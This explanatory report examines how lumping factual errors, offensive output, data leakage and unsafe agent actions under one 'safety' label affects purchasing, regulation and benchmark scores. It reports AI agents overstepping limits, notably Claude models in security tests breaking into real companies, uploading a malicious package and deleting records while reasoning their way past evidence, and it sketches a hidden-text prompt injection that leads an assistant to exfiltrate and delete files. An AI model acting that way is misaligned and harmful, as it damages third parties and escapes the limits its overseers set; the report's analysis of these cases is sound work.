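# How grouping unlike AI failures under one "safety" label affects purchasing and regulation

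## The failures that are called safety problems, and how they differ

An AI safety label is a word, score, grade, certificate or contract clause that covers several kinds of AI failure. Companies and regulators commonly group false statements, offensive output, leaks of private data and harmful actions by software agents under one heading, usually "safety" or "trustworthiness". Purchasing managers then compare products by their safety scores, ministries ask bidders for certificates, and compliance officers work through checklists. The label's usefulness for these purposes depends on how much the failures it covers have in common.

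A company might connect an office assistant to its file store, email system and database. The assistant is built on a large language model, which produces text in reply to text. It could tell an employee that ten days of leave carry over to next year, when the rule allows five. It could answer a customer's complaint with an insult. If a manager asks for last year's budget, it could send the salary file as well. If someone in IT asks it to clear out old test data, it could delete the live customer database.

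Each of these is a failure mode, a distinct way in which an AI system goes wrong, with its own cause, victim and remedy. The answer about leave is a factual error, or hallucination, in which the system states something false or unsupported. Offensive content is output that insults, demeans, sexualises or otherwise breaks content rules. Data leakage is the disclosure of personal, confidential or secret information to someone not entitled to it, as with the salary file. The deletion is an unsafe action, a harmful step taken by an agent, which is the engineering term for a system that can use tools.

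People also use "safety" for rare but severe harms, such as help with a mass-casualty weapon or loss of human control over an AI system. The size of the harm defines this class, so it overlaps with the four failure modes. An unsafe action could lead to a severe harm, but so could an accurate answer to a question about how to make a pathogen spread.

### Four incidents

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind its welfare compliance rules worked as intended. Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025, and in August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's list of errors in it. According to letters the department released under freedom-of-information law, the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, and it used another scholar's article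 to support a point that, according to the academic, the article argues against. Paoli (2025) reports in Fortune that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and cost $290,000. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI tools, which its staff had used to complete citations and summarise a legal case, had likely contributed to the errors. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent a corrected version five weeks after the journalist's enquiry and stood by its findings.

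The offensive content case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic comments, and Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) records the widespread condemnation and the company's efforts to take them down. xAI blamed a code update from the night before, which had brought discarded instructions back into use. The update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which attributes some of the cause to users who provoked it. The harm was public abuse of a group of people, which is hard to measure in money.

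Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, is an example of data leakage. Users could share a conversation through a web link that opened for anyone who had it. Each address contained the conversation's title followed by a random code, and commercial services that log internet lookups recorded the whole address whenever someone opened the page. Anybody could search those logs. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that the security firm Claroc did so in October and found more than 6,800 links. One led to a workplace's holiday calendar, which showed the weeks when dozens of employees would be away that year, information a fraudster could use. Meta paused the feature. Claroc has no evidence that anyone misused the pages, so the known damage is the exposure itself. The leak resulted from how the application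 built its web addresses and had little to do with the language model.

The fullest account of unsafe actions comes from a developer's own tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

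In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it identified them as real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also got into third parties' systems.

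Anthropic changed its view of the cause over the summer. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its first report, published in July, judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. For the September assessment, researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 transcript from chosen points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now names two faults in the models themselves, recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. The difference matters to a buyer because an engineer can close an open network connection in an afternoon, while a fault in a model is present wherever the model is used. Anthropic does, however, think these behaviours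 are unlikely in ordinary use.

### Comparing them

How often each failure happens is the hardest thing to establish, because the available counts measure different things. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports a survey of 400 security decision-makers at large British and American companies, 47% of whom had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. A data security firm paid for the survey, and the figure counts respondents rather than leaks. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, also from a security vendor, collects 188 cases of AI agents doing damage with no attacker involved, but the rate can't be calculated without knowing how many agents were in use. The frequency entries in the table are therefore rough, and much of the rest is judgement based on cases like those above.

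| Failure | Victims | How often | Worst case | Can anyone undo it? | Detection | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Readers who rely on it; people subject to their decisions | Common | A wrong medical, legal or police decision | Usually, if someone notices before acting on it | Checking against a source | Model developer lowers the rate; deploying organisation checks the output |
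| Offensive content | The person or group insulted; the company's reputation | Varies; can jump overnight after an update | Abuse on a mass scale | Partly: posts come down, copies stay | Fast when public; filters | Model developer and application builder |
| Data leakage | People named in the data; the data's owner | 47% of surveyed security leaders report exposure (Mitchell) | Fraud, blackmail, loss of trade secrets | No, once someone has a copy | Often late, and by outsiders | Application builder and deploying organisation |
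| Unsafe action | The system's owner; third parties | 188 collected cases, total use unknown (Cyera) | Lost data, break-ins, physical damage | Only with a working backup, and sometimes not then | Activity logs; victims may notice nothing | All three |
| Severe but rare harm | The public at large | No usable rate | Mass death; lasting loss of control | No | Tests before release, since afterwards is too late | Model developer first, with governments |

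The last column separates three parties that people tend to treat as one when they use a single label. A model developer trains the model, an application builder connects it to tools and data, and a deploying organisation decides who may use the result and for what. One company can fill all three roles, but the repairs still differ by role. In January 2026 Microsoft found that its Copilot assistant was processing emails that users had marked confidential. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes the company as blaming a code issue that affected the sent and draft folders, which a better language model would not have fixed. Approving tools is not enough to prevent incidents either. Among the companies in the BlackFog survey that had had an incident, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

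One incident can also fit more than one row. In September 2026 the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store code (*PixelLeak*). *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains how they got there. Developers had asked coding agents to show before-and-after screenshots of a change. GitHub's command-line program could not attach pictures, so the agents created new public folders, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some of the images showed customer billing records. This was data leakage caused by an unsafe action. A factual error can also lead to data leakage. At Meta in March 2026, an engineer followed flawed advice from an AI agent and gave unauthorised colleagues access to company data for more than two hours, according to ITPro's *Meta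 engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*.

Failures in the same row also vary greatly in severity. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave a safety committee a written report supporting a ban on fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at a match in Birmingham. The report described an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) records an interviewee's account that the fixture came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, which the chief constable confirmed after repeatedly denying to parliament that the force had used AI. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* presents the false match as part of the case for the ban. The timing weakens that account, because the committee first decided to bar the fans on 16 October and received the report on 24 October, when it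 was supposed to consider the question afresh. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, emphasises confirmation bias among the officers. Even so, the invented match was part of the evidence for a decision about whether thousands of people could attend an event, which makes it a more serious failure than an incorrect footnote.

### Risk

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. Suppose the office assistant gives 1,000 wrong answers a year and each costs $100 to correct. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Suppose it also carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that costs $100 million. The expected loss from that accident is also $100,000 a year.

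The two failures still need different handling. If the wrong answers occur independently of one another, their annual cost will nearly always fall between about $94,000 and $106,000, so the company can budget for it. A tenfold rise in wrong answers would also be obvious within a week. The accident will cost nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. The probability of ten years without an accident is 99% if the estimate is right and 90% if the true chance is ten times higher, so ten accident-free years would give the company almost no evidence about which is true.

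A company worth $20 million can lose only $20 million, so its own expected loss from the accident is $20,000, and others bear the remaining $80,000. Without outside pressure, it will spend too little on prevention. Money also can't make up for some losses. An AI agent reportedly deleted the entire edit of a television series weeks before release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*), and a death would be far worse.

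The measured rate of failure also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But a first scan had flagged only 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which the company thought a model could have had internet access, and six of them, or one in 23,500, ended in a break-in. In a simulated replication of such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30% of the time. A vendor could advertise any of these figures, but the one in 69 million is close to useless to a company that wants to give an agent network access and a difficult task.

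### Accident and attack

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks, which is one position in a wider dispute over what "safety" means. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect random corruption. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. To protect against deliberate changes, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

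Testing an assistant on a random sample of ordinary requests gives a fair estimate of how often accidents happen, but not of how often attacks succeed, because attackers choose their requests deliberately. If an assistant ignores 99.9% of malicious instructions and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A clever attacker will do better by learning from the failed attempts.

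The office assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. For example, an outsider emails an invoice with white text on the white page that contains instructions to find the salary file, send it to an outside address and then delete the folder. When an employee asks the assistant to summarise the invoice, the model receives the request and the invoice as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. If the assistant follows the hidden instructions, one attack has caused both data leakage and an unsafe action. Lin and colleagues list the extraction of sensitive information and unauthorised actions among the things attackers can obtain by exploiting such weaknesses. The most reliable fix is to limit what the assistant may do after reading a stranger's document, which addresses both failures but not the leave policy problem.

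Whether a failure looks intentional can depend on whose side it is viewed from. The companies that Claude models entered had suffered break-ins in the ordinary sense, but no person had meant to attack them. The two companies that Anthropic was able to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins.

### Buying and approving AI systems

In procurement, an organisation writes down its requirements, compares offers and signs a contract to buy something. In certification, an outside body attests that a product, or the way a company manages its work, meets a written standard. Conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements, either by checking it itself or through an independent assessor. All three reduce a complicated system to something a busy person can accept or reject, and a safety label is one way to do this.

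Because the failures differ, grouping them under one "safety" label draws three criticisms. The first is that the label hides tradeoffs: a change that reduces one failure can increase another, and a combined result conceals this. The second is that it skews purchasing and compliance, because buyers and providers work towards the score or certificate instead of addressing the failure that would hurt them most. The third, which has the most at stake, is that common failures take up the tests and budgets because they are easy to count, while severe but rare harms get less attention than their size warrants. These are factual claims that need different evidence. Measuring one model before and after a change can settle whether a tradeoff exists. It is harder to find out what buyers would have chosen without the label. A long list of common harms in a rulebook does not prove that anyone neglected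 the rare ones, since money and attention for both can grow together.

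## How regulators and companies came to group them

Engineers who design aircraft, power stations and car brakes have long used "safe" narrowly, to mean free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Zero risk is rarely possible, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable for a particular use, and a system that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another. International standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, for cars, are based on this definition.

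Engineers would not count most failures of the office assistant described above as safety failures. Deleting the customer database would count because it damages property. A wrong answer about employee leave would not, though one about a drug dose could. An insult rarely causes psychological injury severe enough to count, and information security staff have traditionally handled leaked salary files.

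### How the meaning widened

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the engineering definition and describe how far discussions of AI have moved from it. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later spread horizontally to offices and the internet, and vertically to single or unintended acts.

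In AI, "safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, including social injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its own future. A discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain covered bias and labour market disruption alongside misuse and loss of control. The word has also spread to less severe harms, including effects on users' moods, loneliness, emotional dependence and offensive content. Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want safety benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items used to compare models, to cover hate speech and sexual content because they affect wellbeing. The two attribute much of the widening to the technology, since a chatbot that talks to millions of people about anything can do kinds of harm that a reactor's control system cannot.

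Their evidence that the meanings differ is stronger than their evidence of a gradual shift. They compare engineering literature with recent statements by governments, institutes and AI researchers, but do not track how any one group used the word over time. The groups could have used it differently all along. Counting existential risk as a new kind of harm is also debatable, since a pandemic started with an AI system's help would harm human health in the traditional sense. They count it as new because it also includes the loss of human agency, which brake engineers never had to consider.

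Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether broadening the definition of safety is good overall. One benefit they describe is that people who assess a system under a broad definition examine more of its effects, and may notice that reducing one risk raises another. Another is that a broad definition pushes developers to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The drawbacks include disputes over what belongs in the field, unclear responsibility, and a term too broad to guide decisions. They also repeat other researchers' warning about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general gain in a model's abilities as a gain in safety. The benefit of noticing tradeoffs lasts only if assessors keep the results for each risk separate.

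### The official lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework uses "trustworthy" as its umbrella word for seven characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. "Safe" is only one of these and keeps roughly its engineering meaning.

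NIST warns that organisations cannot make an AI system trustworthy by addressing each characteristic of trustworthiness on its own, because tradeoffs usually arise between the characteristics and their importance varies by setting. For example, privacy techniques can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, and an organisation may have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that people can interpret. NIST leaves these choices to the organisation and offers no formula for making them.

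Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, grouped ten topics under "AI safety" in its September 2024 evaluation guide: toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk and unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. NIST lists explainability alongside safety, not as part of it. A supplier that makes its system easier to explain could therefore call this a safety improvement under the Japanese guide but not under NIST's classification.

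Singapore's list is shorter because it was written for companies about to launch an application. In 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, consulted the public on a draft kit for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* gives its title as "Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications". According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Advances AI Safety Efforts to Address Generative AI Risks* (2025), the government hoped to provide the world's first technical testing framework for generative AI applications in real use. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, a guide to the accompanying software, lists the four original risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

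Version 1.0 of IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) added bias in decision-making to the topics in the draft and changed the title. The new title is more accurate, since a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund deadline is unreliable but not dangerous. But the text treats "baseline safety and reliability" as a single goal, which an application reaches by meeting the thresholds its owner has set.

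| List | Factual error | Offensive content | Data leakage | Unsafe action | Severe but rare harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2023 | Under "valid and reliable" | No heading of its own | Under privacy and security | Under "safe" | Under "safe", in general terms |
| Japan, 2024 | Under misinformation | Under toxic output | Under privacy and security | No heading of its own | Partly, under toxic output and high-risk use |
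| Singapore draft, 2025 | Hallucination | Undesirable content | Data disclosure | Omitted | Weapons questions, under undesirable content |
| Singapore, 2026 | Hallucination and inaccuracy | Undesirable content | Data leakage | Omitted; covered in a separate framework | Weapons questions, under undesirable content |

None of the four has a heading for loss of human control over AI. Singapore's lists also omit unsafe action, because the Starter Kit covers applications that generate text, and IMDA lists agents as a subject for future work. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* does include a separate governance framework for agents, updated in May 2026. According to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, organisations following the framework should test how accurately an agent executes tasks, whether it keeps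 to policy and how it uses tools. But a company that tested an agent with the kit alone could report good results without checking whether the agent deletes files.

Adversarial prompts fit awkwardly into the list because they are a method of attack, while the other items are failures. AI Verify Foundation notes that such an attack may draw out incorrect content, undesirable content or sensitive information, so one weakness can appear under two headings.

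The headings are broad. Under undesirable content, the foundation's toolkit has 100 prompts about weapons such as nerve gas, 100 about hate, 25 that check whether the model gives financial advice without a disclaimer, and a set of 198,884 for toxic language. An organisation that reports one figure for undesirable content therefore combines missing disclaimers with responses about chemical weapons. The hallucination tests include 17,487 multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to law. A model that knows more will score higher on these questions, and a developer could present the higher score as a safety gain, which is the confusion described in the warning about safetywashing.

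### What companies say about safety

Companies' public statements range just as widely. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 documents, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched the sites for seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "transparency", and removed irrelevant pages. They then applied critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how people use language to establish authority and assign responsibility. Two researchers developed the categories on samples, and one of them coded the whole set.

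These documents cover risks from bias and toxic language to bioweapons and systems that deceive their makers. They also include OpenAI's promise not to train on business customers' data by default. The companies describe safety as work that never ends, compare it with inspections in nuclear power and aviation, and ask for light regulation, which Anthropic wanted to be "as surgical as possible". They divide responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society. De and colleagues found much less about who would answer for harm that had already happened, so a buyer cannot tell from these statements who would pay if a customer file leaked.

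Some of the breadth comes from the search method, which started from a broad idea of safety and included pages that discussed trust or accountability without using the word "safety". The sample therefore cannot show how widely the companies themselves apply the word. It also excludes Microsoft, because most of its documents addressed business customers. A purchasing manager would read documents of that kind, and companies may be more specific in them.

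### The argument over breadth

The dispute over whether "safety" should cover so many different problems was public by March 2024, when the news site Semafor published *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), which collected objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for preventing human extinction and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He thought it was usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, advised people to name the specific thing that worries them, such as deepfakes.

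The differences in cause, victim and remedy support this advice. Following it takes a buyer little effort, because a contract can mention data leaks as easily as safety. The advice is less helpful when two failures have the same remedy.

Albergotti compared AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm and would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a good reason not to make one agency responsible for every problem that AI causes. But the administration already handles falls, toxic chemicals and noise, which have little in common, by setting separate standards for them, so a shared heading can work if the rules under it stay separate.

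Others feared guilt by association. Someone who attended a meeting of the committee that advises the White House on AI worried that conservatives would come to equate "AI safety" with "woke AI", and that arguments about content moderation would hurt work against bioweapons. Later events partly fit this prediction. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same month, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (quoted in Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*). In the United States, the dispute also reached federal purchasing. These events do not prove that the broad meaning of "safety" was to blame, since a government that wants AI quickly may dislike even narrow safety rules.

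In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise the reverse worry, that people who doubt predictions of extinction will resist all safety measures if they think safety is about extinction. Each side expects the other's subject to put people off, but neither measures how much it does.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in Semafor that the broad meaning of "AI safety" came first. In Nelson's account, academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had always used the broad meaning, and in 2023 the British government tried to narrow it to technical problems of future systems. Albergotti instead says that the term belonged for most of a decade to a small group worried about catastrophe.

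Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for work on AI safety up to 1 November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and selected 383 papers out of 2,783. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest, on "undesirable behavior", included the papers that discuss existential risk directly. Many researchers were evidently working on everyday failures. However, the search terms included "robust" and "align" as well as "safe", so some of these researchers may never have called their work AI safety. The search also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place.

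The review supports only half of Nelson's claim. Its eight types of risk are mostly engineering problems, and they don't show that consumer fraud or the surveillance of workers, two of Nelson's examples, belonged to the field from the beginning. The review also has no separate type for data leakage, and it splits privacy violations between "lack of monitoring" and "system misspecification". The history matters little to a buyer, because an old term can still be too vague for a contract.

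In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They defend this broad definition because they think it best explains what existing safety research has in common and does most to reduce harm. A narrower definition, they argue, would separate related work. For example, they say that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, and that methods for studying a model's internal workings can help with both problems. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

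Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority in such a broad field. They argue that work on these risks would compete on its merits and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not. Their reply depends on people being able to rank projects by the harm they prevent. But technical work is much easier to assess on systems that already exist, as they point out, so any real ranking would favour everyday harms, whatever their importance.

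The argument from shared causes also covers only some failures. Training text may explain hate speech and bomb recipes, but not the leak from Meta's Muse, which came from the application around the model. The definition is for a field of research, and researchers in a broad field can still report a separate result for every risk, so a buyer could accept the definition and reject a single safety grade.

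*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) criticises AI developers for often equating safety with alignment, which means that a system's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. Safety engineers treat what a system is supposed to do as a requirement, and use "safety" for the harm it may cause to others, including while it meets that requirement. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this every time and still cause a crash. The safety requirement is that it does not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

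An assistant that always follows its developer's content rules has met a specification, but a hospital using it still doesn't know how often its answers about doses are wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody can assess the safety of an AI model in general. Similarly, no standard test covers every kind of vehicle, and aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

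This objection is compatible with a broad list of harms. One of Khlaaf's own examples of a hazard is a language model whose text encodes bias against some groups, which is very different from a failure of brakes or boilers. Alignment also remains relevant, since a developer may intend a system to avoid harm, and testing whether it does what the developer intended then gives some evidence of safety. Khlaaf answers that well-meant specifications still have unforeseen effects, so someone must look for hazards separately. The Claude models that broke into outside companies are an example, because they did the damage while pursuing a task their testers had set.

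### Practical reasons for grouping

Grouping also saves work. Testers can test for all four of the Singapore draft's risks with one open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot. Its privacy and violent crime tests use the same procedure, in which the tester sends 100 prompts and a second language model judges the replies. Tests of factual accuracy usually need an answer key instead.

Other risks have no standard test. IMDA recommends a public benchmark for undesirable content but none for data leakage, because what an application can leak depends on the records it can access. If an organisation relies on ready-made tests, its overall "safety" result will therefore cover offensive language much better than the security of its own files.

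Some failures have the same fix. When an application produces undesirable content, leaks data or follows adversarial prompts, IMDA directs testers to the application's filters and system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. For hallucination, IMDA directs them to retrieval, the step in which the application looks up documents. A better filter could therefore improve the first three results without improving factual accuracy.

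A single team can also handle incidents that fall under more than one heading, such as the coding agents that exposed customer records by publishing screenshots. Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team, according to a company statement that Albergotti reports. But such a team can repair only its own company's part of the system.

Finally, one word is easier to communicate than five results. Managers want to know whether they can launch a product, and IMDA helps them decide without claiming that one pass mark suits every application. Each organisation picks the risks that matter for its use and sets the thresholds before testing. For illegal material such as terrorist content, the threshold should be zero failures on the benchmark.

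Choosing the relevant risks takes care, however. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, accuracy and bias matter most, and data leakage could matter less because only staff use the system. IMDA still recommends a few simple leakage tests. Limiting a system to staff is weak protection, since the salary file in the office assistant example reached a colleague.

The word "safety" can also lead readers to expect more protection than the threshold provides. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. If an agency ran every prompt once, an application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass, although IMDA says that even one failure on the highest-stakes questions requires investigation. Khlaaf and Myers West describe the four safety integrity levels that engineers use to grade protective functions. The lowest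 level allows a function to fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it has to act, and the highest in 0.001% to 0.01%. These rates aren't directly comparable with Litmus results, because its prompts are meant to provoke failures. But an engineer who reads that a chatbot has passed its safety test may expect a failure rate much closer to that of the highest level than to 5%.

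## How several test results become one score

To produce a single safety score, someone chooses the tests, puts the results on a common scale, weights each result, combines them and sets a pass mark. Every step involves a judgement about which failures matter, and a reader cannot recover those judgements from the final number alone.

### From tests to a grade

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, is a good example of how test results are combined because much of its method is public. MLCommons is an association that develops tests for AI systems. According to *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, the benchmark's designers wanted one overall grade for people without technical training who ask questions such as "Should I buy this system?"

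The benchmark covers twelve hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy violations, and medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply. The official version uses 12,000 private prompts, about 1,000 for each hazard. These tests cover offensive content well but don't cover unsafe actions. Data leakage counts only if a reply contains someone's private information. The benchmark also excludes inaccurate medical advice, so a reply with the wrong drug dose might pass if it included a disclaimer.

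Several language models act as a jury and mark each reply as violating or acceptable. This puts all twelve hazards on one scale, the percentage of violating replies, but it discards severity. A reply that only just breaks the rules counts as much as detailed instructions for a nerve agent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 79% also reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore severity.

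MLCommons pools all the replies to calculate the overall grade. The prompts are spread evenly across 12 hazards, so each hazard gets one-twelfth of the weight. Suppose one system gives 12 violating replies on every hazard, and another gives 144 on indiscriminate weapons and none on anything else. Both have 144 violations in 12,000 replies, or 1.2%, so they get the same overall grade. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, but a buyer would have to check those grades to see the second system's failures on indiscriminate weapons.

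The grade is mostly relative. MLCommons divides a system's percentage of violating replies by that of a reference, which it builds from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using the worse result of the two. A system with at least three times the reference's percentage is Poor, and one with at least 1.5 times is Fair. Good covers anything below 1.5 times but above half, and Very Good covers half or less. Only the top grade, Excellent, has an absolute limit, with violations allowed in 0.1% of replies. If the reference had 2% violations and a system had 2.4%, the system would be Good. If newer open models then brought the reference down to 1%, the same system would become Fair.

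The grades are also less precise than they look. MLCommons tuned the jury to let as few violations through as possible, so it flags many acceptable replies. The reference has the same bias, which cancels much of the effect, but the margin of error can still span more than one grade. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, MLCommons' page of French results, warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't establish that a system is safe. The same page lists three systems, including a preview of xAI's Grok 3, whose providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave the results out.

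In February 2026, MLCommons announced plans for a "risk label" that would further condense benchmark results for procurement decisions and non-specialist readers.

### Means, minimums and exchange rates

Suppose a buyer has a score from 0 to 100 on each of k tests. Call the scores s₁ to sₖ and the weights w₁ to wₖ, with the weights adding up to 1. There are three common ways to combine them:

- Weighted mean: w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ
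- Weighted geometric mean: s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ
- Minimum: the lowest of s₁, s₂, …, sₖ

Take two invented models tested on four things.

| | Facts | Content | Data | Actions | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 98 | 94 | 60 | 87 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Model B | 84 | 86 | 85 | 89 | 86 | 86.0 | 84 |

With equal weights, A ranks above B on the mean but below B on the other two methods. A scores 29 points worse than B on actions but a total of 33 points better on the other three tests, and in the mean this advantage offsets the deficit on actions.

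The weights in a mean therefore determine how harms trade off, since a gain of wᵢ/wⱼ points on test j offsets a one-point loss on test i. When the weights are equal, one point offsets one point, so a company can make up for a rise in unsafe actions by making its model more polite. Equal weights are also a judgment about how much each harm matters, though people often choose them because they seem neutral. In this example, equal weights give actions 25% of the total and put A ahead, but B overtakes A if actions get more than 27.5% and the other three tests share the rest equally.

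The geometric mean makes a low score harder to offset with gains on other tests. Model A scored 96 on facts and 60 on actions, so one more point on actions raises its result as much as 1.6 more points on facts, the ratio of the two scores. A score of zero on any test with a positive weight makes the whole result zero. Still, A and B end up less than a point apart, and a reader who saw only A's 85.3 could not tell that it had failed 40% of one test.

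When the overall score is the minimum, a high result on one test cannot make up for a low result on another. A buyer who sets a floor of 80 on every test gets the same effect, rejecting A for its 60 on actions and accepting B, whose lowest score is 84. But the minimum ignores everything except the worst result. B could improve on actions from 89 to 99 and its minimum would stay at 84. A 60 on a very hard test also counts as worse than a 70 on an easy one, so the choice of tests matters even more than it does for a mean.

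### Twenty models and ten kinds of risk

Real results show the same problem. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial models for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and graded the replies. Contreras started with 25 prompts in each of ten domains, then removed 24 of the 250 because the software had graded the replies to them inconsistently. This left between 20 and 25 prompts per domain.

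The models' overall means ranged from 52.4% safe replies, for Cohere's Command R, to 86.2%, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The differences between domains were much larger. Models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, the weakest domain. The highest score in that domain was 45.5%, also from Claude Haiku 3.5, so requiring at least 50% in every domain would have rejected all twenty models.

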